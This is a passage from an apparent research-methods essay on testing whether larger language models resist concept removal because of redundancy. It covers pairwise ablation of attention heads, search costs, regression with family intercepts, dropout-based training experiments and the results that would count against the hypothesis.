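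After the first deletion, the researcher runs the sentences through the damaged model and recomputes the class averages. The averages are now equal at the layer of the deletion. If they differ at a later layer, the model has reintroduced the concept, and the new difference is the direction to delete there. Reusing the old direction could leave part of the concept in place and make the concept look more redundant than it is.

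The comparison should use one set of sentences to choose the sites and another to measure the losses. The most damaging head out of 1,440 ranks first partly because of measurement noise, and a larger model has more heads that could rank first by chance. Reusing the same sentences would therefore exaggerate the largest loss from a single site, and more so in larger models.

### Single sites, pairs and growing sets

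Deleting single sites is not enough to test the claim. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports how ablating selected attention heads in two Pythia models affected performance on a task about ambiguous words. In Pythia-14M, the effects were strongest in the layer that performed best. In Pythia-410M, they were very small overall and absent in the best layer, and the paper suggests that the functions of individual heads may overlap. The hypothesis predicts this, but the same result could also come from many small additive contributions, or from selecting heads that the larger model hardly uses for this task.

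Ablating pairs separates these possibilities, at least for two copies. For larger sets, the researcher can repeat the search by Gong and colleagues, each time adding to the deleted set the site whose own effect has grown most. That site may be reacting to damage in general, so the search needs a control. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small and kept the 16 that best matched the three name-writing heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead, the search did slightly worse than chance at ranking the known backup heads above other heads (an AUC of 0.40), and far worse than when they removed the name-writing heads.

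The ranking is less reliable elsewhere. Across twelve tests on several mechanisms, its average rank correlation with measured compensation was only 0.12, so a researcher should treat the ranking as a list of candidates and ablate each set to confirm it.

Each deletion gets one score for the separation left at the last layer and another for the output margin. If separation falls by 90 percent and the margin by 10 percent, the model may barely use what was deleted. If the margin falls sharply while separation stays high, the deletion may have broken something other than the concept.

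### The cost of searching

The search by Gong and colleagues scores every candidate once by running the full set of prompts twice per candidate, plus two shared runs. That is 284 runs for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, and it would be about 2,900 for Pythia-12B. Testing every pair of Pythia-12B's 1,440 heads would take more than a million runs. Each run also takes more computation in a larger model, roughly in proportion to its parameters. Testing all pairs therefore takes about 400 times as much computation in Pythia-12B as in Pythia-410M, because there are 14 times as many pairs and each pair takes about 29 times as much computation.

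No fast method is likely to find the neurons responsible for a behavior in every case. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the neurons vital to a behavior in a given neural circuit, or the smallest set that can produce the behavior alone, is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

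A more practical approach uses the relation between sets of components that are enough to produce a behavior (sufficient sets) and sets whose ablation removes it (removing sets). If heads A and B are full copies, either is enough alone, so a removing set must contain both. In general, a removing set must contain at least one member of every sufficient set. Finding the smallest such set is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, though modern solvers often handle it quickly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds the smallest sufficient circuits using the reverse relation, that a sufficient set must contain at least one member of every removing set. The approach assumes that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. GPT-2 small may violate this assumption, because ablating all 144 heads lowered its margin by less than ablating 26 of them.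 Researchers would therefore still have to check the answer by ablation.

Researchers can also use fewer, larger sites. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends searching over units larger than single neurons for this reason. Researchers could divide each model into 12 blocks of neighboring layers and project the concept direction out of everything a block writes. This gives 66 pairs and 4,096 possible sets at every model size, which is few enough to test them all. Larger models also no longer have more sites just because they have more heads. The drawback is that two copies of the concept within one block count as one site.

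### What each account predicts

The table shows how four measurements should change with model size under five accounts. The first three measurements use the same setting in every model, such as zero ablation or a fixed multiplier. The fourth repeats the best single deletion, with its strength matched to the difference between the classes in each model. All losses are shares of the model's margin before any intervention.

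| As models grow, they have | Loss from the best single site | Interaction of pairs | Smallest removing set | Loss at equal dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | Falls toward zero | Rises with a second copy, then returns to zero with a third | Grows by one site per copy | Falls |
| More additive spread | Falls | Stays at zero | Grows | Falls |
| More concentration | Rises | Stays near zero | Shrinks | Rises |
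| Stronger compensation | Falls | Rises | Grows if backups must be deleted too | Falls |
| Only a weaker dose from the same setting | Falls | Moves toward zero | Grows, or no set is enough | Stays flat |

The loss from the best single site falls in four of the five rows, so a decline in that column alone does little to explain why larger models are harder to change. The interaction between pairs of sites distinguishes additive spread from copies, unless there are three or more copies.

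Copies and compensation can look alike in all four columns. To tell them apart, the researcher can repeat the deletion while fixing the outputs of the other components that write the concept at their values from the intact run, as Gupta and colleagues did. This makes the loss larger if those components compensate by changing their outputs, but has no effect if they are copies that were already active and write the same thing before and after the deletion. A dormant backup counts as compensation under this test.

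A dose of 0 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale is a natural choice for the equal-dose column. It sets each site to the midpoint between its values on the two matched sentences. Weaker interventions are also useful, but they can't replace this one because they may miss redundancy.

Researchers should run the whole comparison twice, once with components as the sites and once with directions, because the two can show different trends.

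### Fitting the trend

With one number per model, such as the share of the margin that survives the best single deletion, a regression can estimate the effect of size:

outcome = family intercept + slope × log₁₀(parameters) + controls

The slope is the change in the outcome for a tenfold increase in parameters. The intercept gives each family its own starting level, so the slope depends only on comparisons within families. Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose three families have the following shares of a concept's effect surviving a deletion:

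| Invented data | 0.1B | 0.32B | 1B | 3.2B | 10B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | | |
| Family B | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |
| Family C | | | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The average rises from 30 to 70 percent. A regression without family intercepts gives a slope of 13.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in size (p = 0.04), which is significant at the usual 0.05 level. But size makes no difference within any family. The average rises because the larger models come more often from family C. With family intercepts, the slope is exactly zero.

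The regression should treat each model as one observation, after averaging over its concepts. Seventeen concepts measured in one model share its training run, depth and quirks, so they are not 17 independent observations. Henry found that the later ablation won in 341 of 493 cases. If all 493 were independent, a result this lopsided would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ by chance. Henry instead tested the 29 models as units and obtained p = 0.0013, which is still significant.

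Ten repeated runs at each of five small sizes would outweigh the rest of the Pythia family in the trend, so the researcher can average the runs at each size and use the variation among them to judge how noisy a single run is.

Four families with four sizes each give 16 models. Fitting four intercepts and one slope leaves 11 degrees of freedom, and each control uses one more, so the regression can include perhaps two or three controls. Depth, training tokens per parameter and the intact margin seem the most important. This first regression should not control for measured redundancy, because redundancy is the proposed reason for the trend and controlling for it could hide the trend.

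The range of sizes matters as much as the number of models. Suppose models in the same family scatter around the trend by 8 percentage points and each family spans a 32-fold range of sizes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope would then extend about 8 points either way, too wide to rule out a moderate trend. If each family spanned a thousandfold range instead, the interval would be half as wide.

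Fitting a single slope also assumes that all families follow the same trend. If removal gets harder with size in two families and easier in the other two, the common slope could be zero, so the results for each family should appear beside it.

### Changing redundancy during training

Even a clear trend with model size would not show that redundancy causes it, because depth, width and skill also grow with size. A stronger test would be to train models of equal size that differ in redundancy. Randomly switching off components during training, a form of dropout, should create this difference.

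Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, trained a 16-layer language model while dropping each layer 20 percent of the time, with the stated aim of inducing redundancy. They then removed every second layer without retraining. The remaining eight layers reached a perplexity of 20.8 on validation text (lower is better), whereas the full model scored 18.3 on test text. Models trained without dropping layers did poorly after similar cuts. A higher drop rate during training helped when more layers were removed.

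The intact model was also slightly better than an existing model of the same size and design, which was trained without layer dropping and had a perplexity of 18.7. In this case, then, training the model to tolerate missing layers did not make it weaker. But Fan and colleagues measured general prediction, not any particular concept. Their network might have learned several copies of each concept, or it might have learned to make each layer a small, independent improvement. Ablating pairs of layers would distinguish between these possibilities.

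A model trained without dropping layers also has some redundancy. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any one layer except the first barely raises such a model's perplexity. This is consistent with the poor results that Fan and colleagues found, because losing one layer is much milder than losing half of them. An experiment still has to measure redundancy in the untreated models, instead of assuming it is zero.

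The closest existing test of editing is in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, by Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025). They trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with and without ordinary dropout, which switches off individual values instead of whole components. They tried to replace facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, a method that learns to edit weights, succeeded slightly more often in the model trained without dropout. ReFT, which edits activations, worked equally well in both.

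Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. This is the causal claim with model size held fixed, but they did not count the copies. Dropout also made their models worse at predicting text, which might make them harder to edit for reasons unrelated to copies. The ReFT result fits the idea of copies in one respect, because their version edited four layers together and could have reached several copies at once. However, they attribute the result to ReFT confining its edits to a separate subspace.

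Liu and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could measure pairwise interactions in the Pythia versions without training anything. The two Pythia sizes are a poor test of scale, however, because the team trained the smaller one on batches of 32 sequences and the larger one on batches of 4.

A full experiment would train models at three or more sizes, each with several drop rates and several random seeds. Even three of each would require 27 training runs, which would probably limit the experiment to models of about a billion parameters. To test the claim about components, the experiment could drop whole attention heads. *UniDrop* (2021) describes two methods that do this, DropHead and HeadMask. Fan and colleagues found that dropping heads alone gave worse results than dropping layers, so the drop rates may need separate tuning. Comparing checkpoints with equal prediction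 loss would avoid mistaking differences in skill for differences in redundancy.

The first step in the analysis is to check that a higher drop rate increased redundancy at all. The second is to measure how much harder the concept became to remove, and whether that is enough to explain the effect of size. As an invented example, suppose that dropping heads at a fixed model size raises the average pairwise interaction by 0.5 logits, and that 10 percentage points more of the concept's effect survive a single deletion. If the interaction is 1 logit higher in the large models than in the small ones, and the relation is linear, redundancy should account for about 20 points of the difference in surviving effect between them. Redundancy would then explain most of an actual difference of 25 points, but if the difference were 60 points, something else would matter more.

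A simpler analysis adds measured redundancy to the regression and checks whether the slope for size shrinks. This can mislead, because the interaction formula subtracts the single-site losses. A measurement error that makes a single-site loss too small also makes the interaction too large, so the two will seem related even if redundancy has no effect. Measuring the loss and the interaction on separate prompts removes the shared error but can't show which one causes the other. Comparing the trained models can show that, provided that dropping components changes removal only through redundancy. One way to check this assumption is to repeat the experiment with dropped layers. If it holds, the same increase in redundancy should make removal harder by a similar amount.

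### Results that would count against the hypothesis

Before running the experiment, researchers should decide how small a trend must be to count as no trend. Suppose they choose 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. A confidence interval for the slope from −3 to 4 would count against the difficulty claim. An interval from −10 to 12 would not, because it includes substantial trends in both directions.

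The difficulty claim would also fail if larger models lost at least as much as smaller ones when every model received the same dose. Any resistance at the original setting would then be due to the strength of the intervention.

The clearest evidence against the spread claim would be a removing set that stays the same size or shrinks as models grow, while interactions stay flat in both pairs and larger sets. A set that grows only in proportion to the total number of heads, as the retrieval heads do between Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B, is harder to classify. It would support the hypothesis as usually stated, which concerns the number of sites, but would give no reason to think that larger models organize concepts differently.

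The causal claim would be in doubt if dropping components clearly increased redundancy but single deletions still removed just as much. It would also be in doubt if larger models remained harder to change after all the known copies were deleted together. In that case, the researcher would have to rule out copies that the search had missed, which are most likely in the largest models because searching them exhaustively is infeasible.
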